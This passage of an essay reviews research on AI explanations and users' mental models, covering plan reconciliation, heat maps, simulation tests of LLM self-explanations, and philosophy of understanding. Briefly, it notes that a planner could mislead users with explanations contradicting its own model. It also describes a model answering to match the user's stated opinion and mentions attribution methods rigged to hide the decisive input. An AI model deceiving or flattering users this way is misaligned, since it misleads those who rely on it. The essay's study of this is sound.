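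| All three facts | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Best |

The second row is the minimally complete explanation, since one correction is enough. To find it, the program starts from the user's model and tries corrections one at a time. After each one, it computes the lowest possible cost in the corrected model and checks whether the robot's plan achieves it. If no single correction works, it tries pairs and then larger sets, so the first set that works is the smallest. To save time, it starts with corrections to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the user expects.

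The third row shows that one more true fact can undo a minimal explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. The smallest monotonic explanation for Fetch is in the fourth row. To find it, the program starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of corrections that it can safely leave out. Even with this explanation, the user still can't say why the robot tucked in its arm, because she now thinks it could just as well have crouched.

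They tested the method on simulated users, created by deleting random parts of the planner's model. One or two corrections out of ten were enough in four problems about a rover, but in four delivery problems the user needed four or all five of the missing facts. The search can be slow. For one block-stacking puzzle, it took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

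In the loan example, suppose the applicant believes that the program looks only at income and approves anyone who earns more than 30,000. She expects an approval, so the refusal puzzles her. The bank can resolve this by telling her that the limit is 40,000, but that is the letter that misled her about her second application. Requiring a monotonic explanation wouldn't protect her either, because this one is already monotonic, in that nothing else she could learn about the program would make the refusal surprising again. The method guarantees only that one output will no longer surprise her, but she needs a model that predicts the next one correctly.

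The bank could also have resolved the puzzle by telling her that a default leads to a refusal. That correction is just as small, so the method does not favor either one. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some corrections more than others, even when the corrections are equivalent in theory.

A more basic difficulty is that the planner has to know what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it does, and leave learning users' models to other research. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) suggests a way to rely less on this knowledge. The user asks why the plan doesn't do something else, and the planner treats her question as an extra constraint on the problem. In the Fetch example, she could ask why the robot doesn't move straight away, and the planner would find that no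 plan with that constraint works.

A planner with access to the user's mental model could also use it to mislead the user. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the planner's own model. They note that without this restriction, a planner could make its plan look best by giving the user information that contradicts its own model.

### The study with damaged maps

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tried the method on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their scenario, a robot searches a damaged building while a human commander outside relies on an old map, and rubble may block some of the paths it shows.

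In one experiment, 22 students played the robot and each had to justify 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. The twelve students who weren't told to be brief mostly marked every difference between the two maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Some participants also did things the theory doesn't cover, such as comparing the route with a specific alternative. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that an explanation can be shorter if the robot has already completed its route, because a commander who has seen it come through a corridor can work out that there is no rubble there.

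In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander. They earned 50 points for judging correctly whether a route was the best one or merely workable, and lost 20 for a wrong judgement and 5 for each explanation they asked for. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. When players received a full or a minimally complete explanation, the right answer was always that the route was the best one, so a player who trusted the robot blindly would have done well. Blind trust probably doesn't explain all the correct answers, because some players received corrections that covered only the actions in the plan. On a few maps, these corrections couldn't prove that the route was the best, and players generally got those right too. But every group had access to explanations, so we don't know how much the explanations helped.

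Players asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. The theory assumes that the user can find the best plan in her model as easily as the planner can. Chakraborti and colleagues interpret these requests partly as a sign that people can't.

A robot can also avoid explaining by choosing a route that the commander expects, but that route can be inefficient. On average in this study, the robot's best routes had a cost of 5.5 and required 2.5 corrections to the map. Routes that looked best on the old map required no corrections but had a cost of 16.

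### Gaps that readers fill with human reasons

The planner's method treats a correction as if the user added it to her mental model and changed nothing else. Real users also add things that nobody told them. Jacovi and colleagues, who require a mental model to be coherent, think such additions are a major reason explanations fail.

In one hypothetical example, dirt on a self-driving car's camera makes the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. The car therefore drives at 50, hits a bump it cannot detect, leaves the road and crashes into a wall. A full account covers how the software represented the situation (the misread sign), what led it to do so (the dirt), and what affected the outcome without affecting the software (the bump).

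Suppose the manufacturer says only that the car was going 50 where the limit was 20. People who do this are usually reckless or in a hurry, so a reader may decide that the software ignores speed limits. She would then expect the car to speed everywhere and wouldn't think to clean the camera. Jacovi and colleagues compared a wide range of AI explanation methods with their full account and found that each method left out at least one part of it.

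People readily explain the behavior of non-human things with human reasons. Miller cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which viewers attributed beliefs and desires to simple shapes moving on a screen. According to Jacovi and colleagues, a 2021 study by Ehsan and others found that even students of AI attributed human-like thinking to AI systems, and that the effect was stronger when the explanation was in ordinary language. Chatbots probably encourage this more than anything else, because they give their explanations in fluent sentences.

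Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turn this habit into a formula that predicts what people will conclude from a heat map. In their theory, people start by assuming that the AI will classify an image as they would. When they see a heat map, they compare it with the parts of the image that they themselves would point to as reasons for each possible label. The more similar the two are for a label, the more they favour that label. As a formula, the belief that the AI chose label c for image x, given heat map e, is

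P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / (sum of the same product over all labels)

P(c | x) is the person's belief in c without the heat map. The term p(e | c, x) is how likely the person would be to give that heat map as a reason for c. It is proportional to exp(−λ(1 − similarity)), where λ sets how fast it falls as the heat map becomes less like the person's own.

For example, one image in their study could be labelled as a toaster or as a quill. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI chose "toaster". The heat map has a similarity of 0.2 to the parts she would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to those she would mark for a quill. If λ is 5, the heat map favours "quill" by a factor of exp(3), which is about 20. Her belief in "quill" rises from 30% to 90%. (These numbers are invented, but in the study a heat map did shift people from "toaster" to "quill", which was correct.)

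Yang and colleagues tested the formula on 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. One group guessed the AI's label without a heat map and another guessed with one. Others drew around the parts of the image they thought important for a given label. The correlation between the formula's predictions and people's average guesses was 0.86. When the researchers replaced parts of the formula with less psychologically realistic ones, the predictions got worse. People had only two labels to choose from, though, so we don't know how well the formula would predict their guesses if they had more choice.

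If the theory is right, a faithful heat map can leave a reader's beliefs unchanged. Suppose an AI calls a mole cancerous because of the surgeon's ink marks beside it, and the heat map highlights the ink. A doctor wouldn't give ink as a reason for either diagnosis, so the similarity is equally low for both. The formula therefore predicts that her belief about the AI's output won't change. In practice she might become suspicious of the AI, but the formula doesn't account for that.

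### What a single cause suggests

Readers also draw conclusions from which cause an explanation mentions. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg) gives the example of Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She is good at one subject and bad at the other, but her flatmate has forgotten which. When Suzy says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!", we conclude that anatomy was her weak subject, because we know that people tend to mention the unusual cause.

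The tendency reverses when either cause would have been enough. In an earlier experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard, people watched films of two balls heading for a third. Each ball first had to get past a barrier, and one got through 80% of the time, the other 20%. In the test film both balls got through, and the third ball went through a gate. If both balls were needed to send the third through the gate, people said it went through because of the ball that was unlikely to get past the barrier. If either ball was enough, they mentioned the likely one.

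Kirfel and colleagues found that listeners use both patterns. From an explanation, people who knew how the causes combined could infer whether the cause it mentioned was normal or unusual, and people who knew which cause was unusual could infer how the causes combined.

A loan refusal letter could mislead an applicant about how the bank's program decides. Suppose she has a low income and a past default, and either is enough for refusal. She knows that the program uses both facts, but not how it combines them. She also knows that low incomes are common among the bank's customers and defaults are rare. If the letter mentions only her default, she may wrongly infer that the program refuses only people with both faults, and that a higher income would get her the loan. If it mentions only her low income, she may correctly infer that either fault is enough. Both inferences assume that the bank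 chooses which cause to mention as people do in conversation. Software that mentions the input with the largest attribution score chooses differently, and the applicant has no way of knowing this.

Listeners benefit when an explanation picks out causes the way people do. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), people tried to work out the rule behind the outcomes of random draws from urns. Those who were also told which draw people would pick as the cause came significantly closer to the rule than those who saw only the outcomes, and they also did better than those given other explanations of which draws were relevant.

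A bank could try to prevent wrong inferences by explaining everything, but *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* warns that if we explain something a listener already understands, she may take it as a sign that she hasn't understood it.

### Wrong models that persist

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that a user's first ideas about an AI can be hard to change. The study was part of a research programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Participants had each spent 50 to 100 hours playing the strategy game StarCraft 2. In a small version of the game, they defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers had built the helper to perform badly in about a third of the attacks, so participants had good reason to learn when it would fail.

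Many users explained the AI helper's behaviour as they would a person's, saying that it got overwhelmed or was scared of big enemies. One thought it went for the biggest enemy, when it was apparently doing something much simpler, such as attacking the nearest one. Several concluded after a few failures that the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it again. They had learned from commercial games to expect an AI that nearly always performs well.

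Some participants understood correct explanations but rejected them, saying they made no sense because a human would never fail in that way. One of the built-in faults, for example, made the helper stop fighting when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. In Yang's theory, people judge an explanation by the reasons they themselves would give. Nobody would give a reason like this one, so we would expect people to resist the explanation even though it is true.

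The team had more success when they told participants in advance what to expect from the helper and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. The team also had participants read explanations aloud and say what each one meant. After this, participants had better mental models and scored higher in the game. There was no evidence of significant improvement before they received explanations. Some participants learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left so that the helper would keep fighting.

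Druce and colleagues don't say how many participants held on to their first ideas, and they report the wrong models as observations, not measured results. The improvement followed from tutorials, examples and explanations together, so we can't tell which was responsible. Still, the effort involved suggests that one paragraph in a letter may not be enough to correct a user's model.

Sometimes there is no simple model for the user to learn. The same team trained an agent to play Amidar, an old arcade game, and it appeared to dodge enemies skilfully. But when they removed the enemies or moved the player, its score fell sharply, because it had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule. A user who thought it was avoiding enemies would have predicted its play wrongly once the game changed. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler and more consistent AI may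 work better with people than a more capable one they can't predict.

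## Testing whether users end up with an accurate model

People with a wrong model of a system often find out only when the system surprises them. The applicant discovered that her default mattered when the bank refused her a second time. To catch such mistakes earlier, researchers try to measure what users believe about a system after they receive an explanation. They can ask users to describe how the system works, rate how well they understand it, or predict what it will do.

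Suppose the bank had tried all three on the applicant after sending the letter that mentioned only her income. She would have said that the program checks whether people earn at least 40,000. This leaves out the default, but the bank couldn't tell whether she didn't know about it or just didn't think to mention it. She would probably have rated her understanding highly, because the letter was short and clear. But when asked what the program would decide if she earned 45,000, she would have said "approve", which the bank could have marked as wrong.

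### Ratings and descriptions

In the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire from Holzinger's group, the user rates ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two of the statements are that the explanations helped her understand causality and that she didn't need support to understand them. The score is the sum of her ratings divided by 50. In the group's own trial, one doctor's ratings of a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease added up to 43, a score of 0.86.

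That sounds high, although someone who strongly disagreed with everything would still score 0.2. More importantly, nobody compares the answers with the system. The applicant could sincerely agree with almost every statement in the questionnaire even if the letter misled her. Holzinger's group defined causability by the causal understanding a person reaches, but the questionnaire measures how much she thinks she understands.

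People are poor judges of whether their own mental models are accurate. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker when people had to recount the plot of a film or describe a procedure such as baking biscuits, so writing things down doesn't lower people's confidence equally in everything they know.

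Michael Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion with AI explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). Their participants, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, had no technical training. They saw feature attributions for individual decisions and had to work out how the program behaved in general. They rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it. The applicant is in much the same position, because the refusal letter explains one decision and she has to infer the rule.

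Researchers learn more about what people believe from their descriptions. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2013) studied what 17 people came to believe about a program that recommends music. They varied the explanations' completeness (how much of the program they covered) and soundness (how truthfully they described each part). Completeness helped people's mental models more than soundness did. But people found heavily oversimplified explanations more demanding and lost trust in them.

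This result is tentative because there were so few participants, but it fits our example. The letter that mentioned only the applicant's income was sound but incomplete. A letter saying that the program looks for "a decent income and a clean record" would have been less exact, but it would have warned her about the default.

Descriptions also miss knowledge that people use but can't state. For example, doctors followed medical rules they couldn't justify to Clancey's team.

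### Asking for predictions

In a simulation test, someone predicts what the system will output on new or altered inputs. If their predictions improve after they see an explanation, it has probably improved their model of the system. But a careless test can produce good scores for other reasons, and Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal designed the tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) to rule those out.

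An explanation can give away the output it explains. Anyone who reads "we refused her because of her default" can predict the refusal without understanding the system. Hase and Bansal therefore explained some cases and tested people on others. If a system is usually right, people can also predict its outputs by working out the correct answers themselves, so the researchers balanced cases the system got right with cases it got wrong. Because many outputs are easy to predict without an explanation, they also tested people before showing them any.

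Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods on text and tables of data, and found clear evidence of an improvement in only two situations. LIME, a feature attribution method, helped people predict outputs for tables, and a method that compares a case with typical examples helped in tests with altered inputs. The ratings they collected of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

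The explanations in that study came from separate programs. Language models can now explain their own answers in fluent prose, which might be easier to learn from.

### Twenty-eight people and GPT-4

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted how it would answer a similar question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5.

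Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The proportion of correct predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

The test used 700 follow-up questions, so two percentage points is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth warn that the study was too small to measure small effects well. The results also depended on how the follow-up question differed from the original.

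| Change to the question | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a fact | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?" | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | France has a president, not a king | 36% | 40% |
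| Rewritten freely by a language model (average of three sets) | | 53% | 53% |

The result in the fourth row is below the 50% that tossing a coin would give. People had definite expectations about how GPT-4 would handle a reversed assumption, but these were usually wrong, and the explanations hardly corrected them.

The volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction. They did well when the explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the new question. For example, one explanation referred to a programme that gives eligible American pupils free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped less when the follow-up changed a condition they didn't cover. One volunteer noted that the explanation included the phrase "if all conditions align", but the conditions were now different.

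Some explanations made people worse at predicting a model's answers. In one, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer wrongly concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and dropped a correct prediction. The comparison was plausible, but it didn't determine GPT-4's answer about police work.

The volunteers became much surer that they were right but were only slightly less likely to be wrong. This gap between confidence and accuracy may matter more to a user than the small gain in accuracy, because someone who knows she is guessing may check before she acts.

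### Language models as the readers

A much larger study reached a more favourable conclusion, but it had no human readers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 language models make judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave a company. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, then tried to predict each model's answer to a slightly different case, once without its explanation of the original judgement and once with it.

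The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Earlier researchers had often altered a case by inserting random words or asking a language model to rewrite it, which can produce patient records that make no medical sense. Mayne and colleagues instead mostly looked for another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.

With the explanations, the predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model they were predicting. These figures are hard to compare, because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can't gain more than ten points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain:

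gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right about 70 cases out of 100 without explanations and 80 with them. Explanations cut its mistakes from 30 to 20, so the gain is 10/30, or one third. A gain of 1 would mean that explanations removed every mistake, and a negative gain would mean that the predictor made more mistakes with them. When accuracy without explanations is already very high, a small change in accuracy has a large effect on the gain. Going from 98% to 99% is a gain of one half, although it corrects only one prediction in a hundred.

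The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. By topic, average gains were lowest for moral dilemmas (6%) and highest for diabetes (43%). Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated that always predicting the most likely answer would give gains of 78% for one model and 91% for another, but the measured gain for both was about 35%.

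Depending on the model, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. One came from GPT-5.2, which had to decide what a car should do if it would kill four men by driving straight on and four women by swerving. It chose to drive straight on, and said it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive straight on again. The rule "spare the women" fits both answers, but two answers aren't enough to show that GPT-5.2 was following it.

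When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the misleading explanations came mostly from the models' difficulty describing how they used the relevant facts, not from an attempt to hide a bias.

They present the gain as a measure of faithfulness, since a faithful explanation should help a reader predict related outputs. But a gain doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation can help with predictions without describing what produced the answer. Their own experiment shows this. When they replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the replacements provided roughly nine tenths of the original gain across five families of models. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell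 from 35.9% to 31.7%.

The replacement explanations came from models that had no access to the calculations they were explaining, so most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer. The remaining tenth of the benefit suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about the model that an outsider lacks.

### Training for predictable explanations

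If an explanation can be scored by how well it helps predict a model's answers, developers can also train the model to write explanations that score higher. Hase and Potts call their version of this Counterfactual Simulation Training. It is the method used to train a model to mention when a hint had influenced its answer.

In one of their examples, a woman ate a doughnut that her husband was saving for breakfast. She asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before the training, the model answered no and reasoned that eating a doughnut is a minor matter. Afterward, it wrote that it would normally answer yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". Its answer still followed her opinion, but a reader could now predict that it would have answered yes if she hadn't given one.

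The improvement on ordinary altered questions was small, and not all of it came from better explanations. In two of the four sets of questions, the model's answers had become more consistent, so a second model could predict them better even without reading the reasoning. In the other two sets, the benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 in one and 3 in the other.

A user may not care which of these happened, since either makes the system easier to predict. But a developer who looked only at the final accuracy would think all four sets showed better explanations.

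### When the explanation is out of sight

The applicant will probably not have the bank's letter in front of her when she decides whether to apply again. Most tests let people consult the explanation while they predict, so they partly measure whether people can follow instructions. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested people both with and without the explanation in view.

The study's 340 participants had to predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six properties, such as a wine's alcohol content. Some participants got rules in the form of a decision tree. Others got a weight for each property, to multiply by the property's value before adding up the results. A third group got both. Both kinds of explanation matched the network's classifications in 90% of the test cases.

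With the tree in view, people who had learned rules predicted 78.7% of the mushrooms and 74.8% of the wines correctly. Without it, they predicted 63.9% of each correctly. People who had learned weights did about equally well with and without the list in view. For wines, they got 72.3% right from memory, clearly better than people who had learned rules. For mushrooms, people who had learned rules did better as long as they could see the tree.

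Interviews with 24 students in an earlier part of the study suggest why. To use a tree from memory, people had to recall which property came first, its threshold, which branch to take, and then the next property and threshold. Some remembered the tree's shape but forgot a name or confused two numbers. People with weights could rely on a rough impression, for example that high alcohol counts towards one class and high vinegar taint counts against it.

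The participants also took a harder test, in which they had to change one property so that the network would change its output, much as the applicant has to do to get a loan. For wines, people with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people with rules only 26.8%. People with rules tended to make small changes that just crossed a threshold in the tree, but the tree only approximated the network, whose real thresholds were often somewhere else. This was a bigger problem than poor memory, and it shows that someone can have an accurate model of an explanation and still have an inaccurate model of the system.

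These figures probably overstate how well the explanations work. The researchers turned away another 300 people, roughly half of those who tried, for failing a simple comprehension test at the start, but a bank can't turn away applicants who don't understand its letter.

### Watching what people do

Researchers can also infer a user's model from how she uses a system. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) did this with a game in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. The 45 participants heard 16 French passages and saw a computer's English translation of each. They could have a professional retranslate any sentence. A second program then used the English text to answer a question about the passage.

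The participant earned up to 12 points if the program answered correctly and lost six if a translation error made it fail. Each request for a professional translation reduced the reward, so a participant who requested one for every sentence would always get the right answer but earn nothing. To score well, the participant had to know where the translation system was likely to fail.

Participants improved as they went along, except those with only basic French. They quickly learned to distrust English that was incomplete or sounded unnatural, but they hardly noticed that the system did worse on sport than on science.

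Each of three groups of 15 people saw a different kind of help.

| Help | Correct answers | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| A transcript of what the system heard | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Likely errors highlighted | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlighting produced the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people tended to have every highlighted sentence translated again. They could do that without a model of the system. If Han and colleagues had reported only the correct answers, highlighting would have looked like the best explanation.

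People with transcripts did slightly better on both measures than people with no help, but not at every level of French. Intermediate speakers scored 56.7 with transcripts and 30.0 without help, while fluent speakers scored 54.2 and 71.0. Perhaps the fluent speakers listened less carefully when they could read. Each of these groups had only five or six people, so the differences may also be due to who happened to be in them.

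A better mental model does not always lead to better use. *From Use to Oversight*, a study of AI writing assistants, had 48 people write a job application letter with a program that suggested sentences. Half watched a four-minute video about how to use the program. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers had secretly made the program add a grammar or spelling mistake to two of every five suggestions.

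The people who saw the longer video did better on questions about how the program worked and found it easier to use. But their letters contained more errors, and they accepted more of the faulty suggestions. This surprised the researchers, who had seen the opposite in a pilot study with eight people.

The researchers suggest overtrust as a possible cause. Another is that fewer people in this group were native English speakers (42%, compared with 67% in the other group). They found no sign that this explained the faulty suggestions people accepted, but with 24 people in each group they could easily have missed it.

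The longer video also left out the part of the program that mattered most for the task. It explained that a language model writes the suggestions and that the program filters them, but not that the program then adds mistakes. Its viewers had a more detailed mental model than the other group and answered the researchers' questions correctly, but had no better idea of when the program would fail. For comparison, the researchers cite a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people who were taught how a music recommender worked had more accurate mental models and were happier with the results.

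### Why machine readers gain more than people

Hong and Roth's volunteers were wrong 38.6% of the time without explanations. Explanations lowered that by two percentage points, which is a gain of about 5% under Mayne's formula. The language models in Mayne's study gained 11 to 37%.

The tests were very different, though. Mayne's altered cases changed one or two items on a short list, and an explanation could list the items that mattered. Hong and Roth asked about general knowledge, and many of their follow-up questions introduced something that GPT-4 hadn't discussed, so people might do much better on Mayne's cases.

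Hong and Roth also gave their questions to two language models. With explanations, the stronger model's score rose by about 15 points and the weaker one's by about 31. These gains are much larger than people's, but this comparison isn't fair either, because the people saw only GPT-4's explanations, while the language models also saw those of two other models. The language models could also decline to make a prediction, which seems to have been scored as a mistake.

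This would explain why the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations when a follow-up question added a fact, while people scored 76%. If the model often declined to answer, an explanation could raise its score just by encouraging it to guess. People had to guess every time, so they couldn't gain in this way.

Part of the difference may be real. A language model can compare a new case with every clause of an explanation without getting tired. People skim, and they judge an explanation partly by whether it makes sense to them, as the volunteer did with the police officers. They also did barely better than guessing at identifying which sentence in a reasoning text had affected another. Language models may also have an advantage because they learned from much the same text as the models they were predicting, so they may interpret a vague phrase the way the other model used it. None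 of these studies tested that possibility.

The difference between human and machine readers matters because developers prefer machine readers, which are cheap and fast enough to use during training. Hase and Potts used them throughout. Anyone could understand the model's admission about the doughnut, but we don't know whether people would notice the subtler changes that helped a language model with ordinary questions. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model was a poor substitute for people, because it made the same yes/no prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, when chance alone would produce 50% agreement.

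To find out how much of the difference is real, researchers could give people and language models the same explanations and altered cases, and require both to guess every time. Before sending out a new letter, a bank could run a small version of this test. It could show a draft to some applicants and a language model, and ask both what the program would decide if the income were 45,000 and the default were still on record.

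## Whether an accurate mental model is what explanation is for

A bank that tests its draft letter in this way may be wrong to treat correct predictions as the purpose of explaining. People might get an accurate model of a system without any explanation, or have an accurate model and still lack something they wanted from an explanation.

### Learning by trying things out

Suppose the bank's website has a calculator that gives a decision for any income, with a box to tick for a default. The refused applicant tries it for ten minutes and works out the whole rule. She now knows more than the letter told her, although nobody has explained anything to her.

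Peter Lipton argued in *Understanding without Explanation* (2009) that people often come to understand something without having an explanation of it. He identified understanding with the benefits we get from an explanation, such as knowing what caused something, and thought we could also get them in other ways. Khalifa's *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* recounts his examples. Someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can come to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, even if she can't put it into words. A scientist can learn why a complicated machine behaves as it does by becoming an expert at using it. Lipton held that an explanation has to be explicit, so in his view these people understand without having one.

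Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, replies that the person with the orrery has grasped an explanation but can't pass it on. On his view, we understand why something happens only if we grasp a correct explanation of it. An explanation is a set of propositions with a certain structure, such as a deduction from laws. To grasp it, we have to see that the propositions are true and how they fit together, but we don't have to be able to state them.

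Both philosophers would accept that the applicant can learn the rule from the calculator, so their disagreement about whether what she has learned is an explanation matters less to her than it seems to. She can learn the rule without the bank giving her an explanation in words.

Khalifa takes a middle position. He grants Lipton's examples but argues that explanation is still the standard for judging them, because in every case some explanation would have provided more understanding. He imagines Dan, who knows that flipping a switch makes a device oscillate but may have no words for either, and Emily, who knows the same and can also say it. Being able to say it matters when somebody needs to complain. If the applicant's record shows someone else's default, she has to be able to write that the bank refused her partly because of a debt that isn't hers.

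Khalifa also points out that manipulating something doesn't guarantee that we understand it. If the applicant had left the default box ticked throughout, the calculator would have shown a refusal for every income she entered, and she might have concluded that the bank had stopped lending. She would soon notice her mistake with only two inputs, but on a form with 30 questions she would need someone to tell her where to look.

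### Right predictions from the wrong cause

In another of Lipton's examples, Malloy, a much better boxer than Wilson, has agreed to lose to him in the tenth round, but Wilson knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Lipton thought a spectator who knew only about the agreement could understand why Wilson won. Strevens disagrees, because the agreement didn't produce the result.

The version of the lender's program that checks income first has the same structure. It refused the applicant because of her income, without looking at her default. A friend who knows only about the default would predict the refusal correctly but be wrong about what caused it. We can catch his mistake by asking what would happen if she cleared the debt, since he would expect an approval and the program would still refuse her.

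A harder case is someone who also gets all the altered cases right, such as an applicant who knows the lender's rule but is wrong about which check comes first. Her mistake would matter only if she had to repair the program.

Páez would say that she understands the program. Following Henk de Regt and other philosophers of science, he treats understanding as the ability to use what we know, for instance to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, to fix a system or to exploit it. He quotes Petri Ylikoski's view that we judge a person's internal model by her performance, not her performance by her internal model. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* sets a stricter standard, requiring our mental models to include the correct causal and logical properties behind whatever we want to explain. Someone who wrongly believed that a language model adds by carrying the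 one would not meet this standard, even though he could predict every sum that the model gets right.

Páez's standard has the advantage that we can test it. But any test covers a limited number of cases, and people can do well on those for the wrong reasons. For example, somebody might think that a network uses income when it has learned to use only unemployment. They would pass any test drawn from records in which unemployment and low income always went together, but would mispredict the network's output for an unemployed applicant with a good income. Getting the causes right is useful even to people who care only about predictions, because it makes their predictions likely to stay accurate in new cases.

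People can also know the correct explanation and be unable to use it. Strevens describes someone who knows an explanation without grasping it. She has learned from a reliable source that Newton's laws imply Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but can't see how. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) says that we grasp a property roughly to the extent that we can recognise instances of it. An applicant might recite that the bank refuses people who have a default, but not realise that a disputed phone bill she never paid counts as one. She would correctly answer a test question that included the words "default on record", and still be surprised when the bank refused her.

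### Models that are false on purpose

Many explanations of AI outputs come from a second program that imitates the original. LIME, for example, builds a simple weighted sum that behaves roughly like the original network for inputs close to the one being explained. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses what he calls the rationalization objection to such methods. The second program computes its answers differently from the network and sometimes gets different ones, so critics say it can only rationalize the network's output.

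Fleisher answers that scientists do something similar whenever they use an idealized model, which misrepresents its subject deliberately. The standard example is the ideal gas law:

pressure × volume = n × R × temperature

Here n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. The law assumes that the particles in a gas do not interact, although they do. Physicists have a more accurate equation, which we can write as

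(pressure × volume) / (n × R × temperature) = 1 + B/v + C/v² + ...

where v is the volume for a fixed amount of gas, and B, C and so on depend on how the particles interact. If the gas is thin, v is large and everything after the 1 almost vanishes. The ideal gas law is therefore nearly right for thin gases, and it also shows us something that the longer equation obscures, which is that the interactions hardly matter. At high pressure they do matter, and physicists use other laws.

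Strevens concludes that the ideal gas model is correct even though its assumption that distant particles exert no forces on each other is literally false. When physicists use the model to explain why halving the volume of a gas roughly doubles its pressure, the assumption means that these forces make no difference to the result, which is true. By the same reasoning, an economic model that assumes people are perfectly rational explains an outcome only if their actual irrationality makes no difference to it, which Strevens says is often far from obvious.

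Some simplifications fail this test. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the Dutch public health institute's 2021 model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computing time, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to highways, and the modellers later removed the limit.

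The idea that we may distort only what makes no difference works well for refusal letters. Suppose the bank's trained network has an income limit that varies between 39,900 and 40,100, depending on the applicant's other details, and the letter gives the limit as 40,000. For someone who earns 35,000, the variation makes no difference and the letter is a good idealization. For someone who earns 39,950, the same letter may be wrong about why the network refused him. The letter that left out our applicant's default was a bad idealization even though everything in it was true.

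By this standard, Sullivan finds that feature attributions and counterfactual explanations often fail. She cites a comparison in which the best attribution method agreed with the original system almost 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. This alone doesn't prove much, since the ideal gas law is also wrong in some conditions. What matters is whether the errors affect the answer a user needs. She also cites a more damaging result from 2020, when Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP can be made to hide the input that mattered most to a classification. So Fleisher seems right that falsehood isn't a decisive objection to these methods, but someone still has to check what each explanation distorts.

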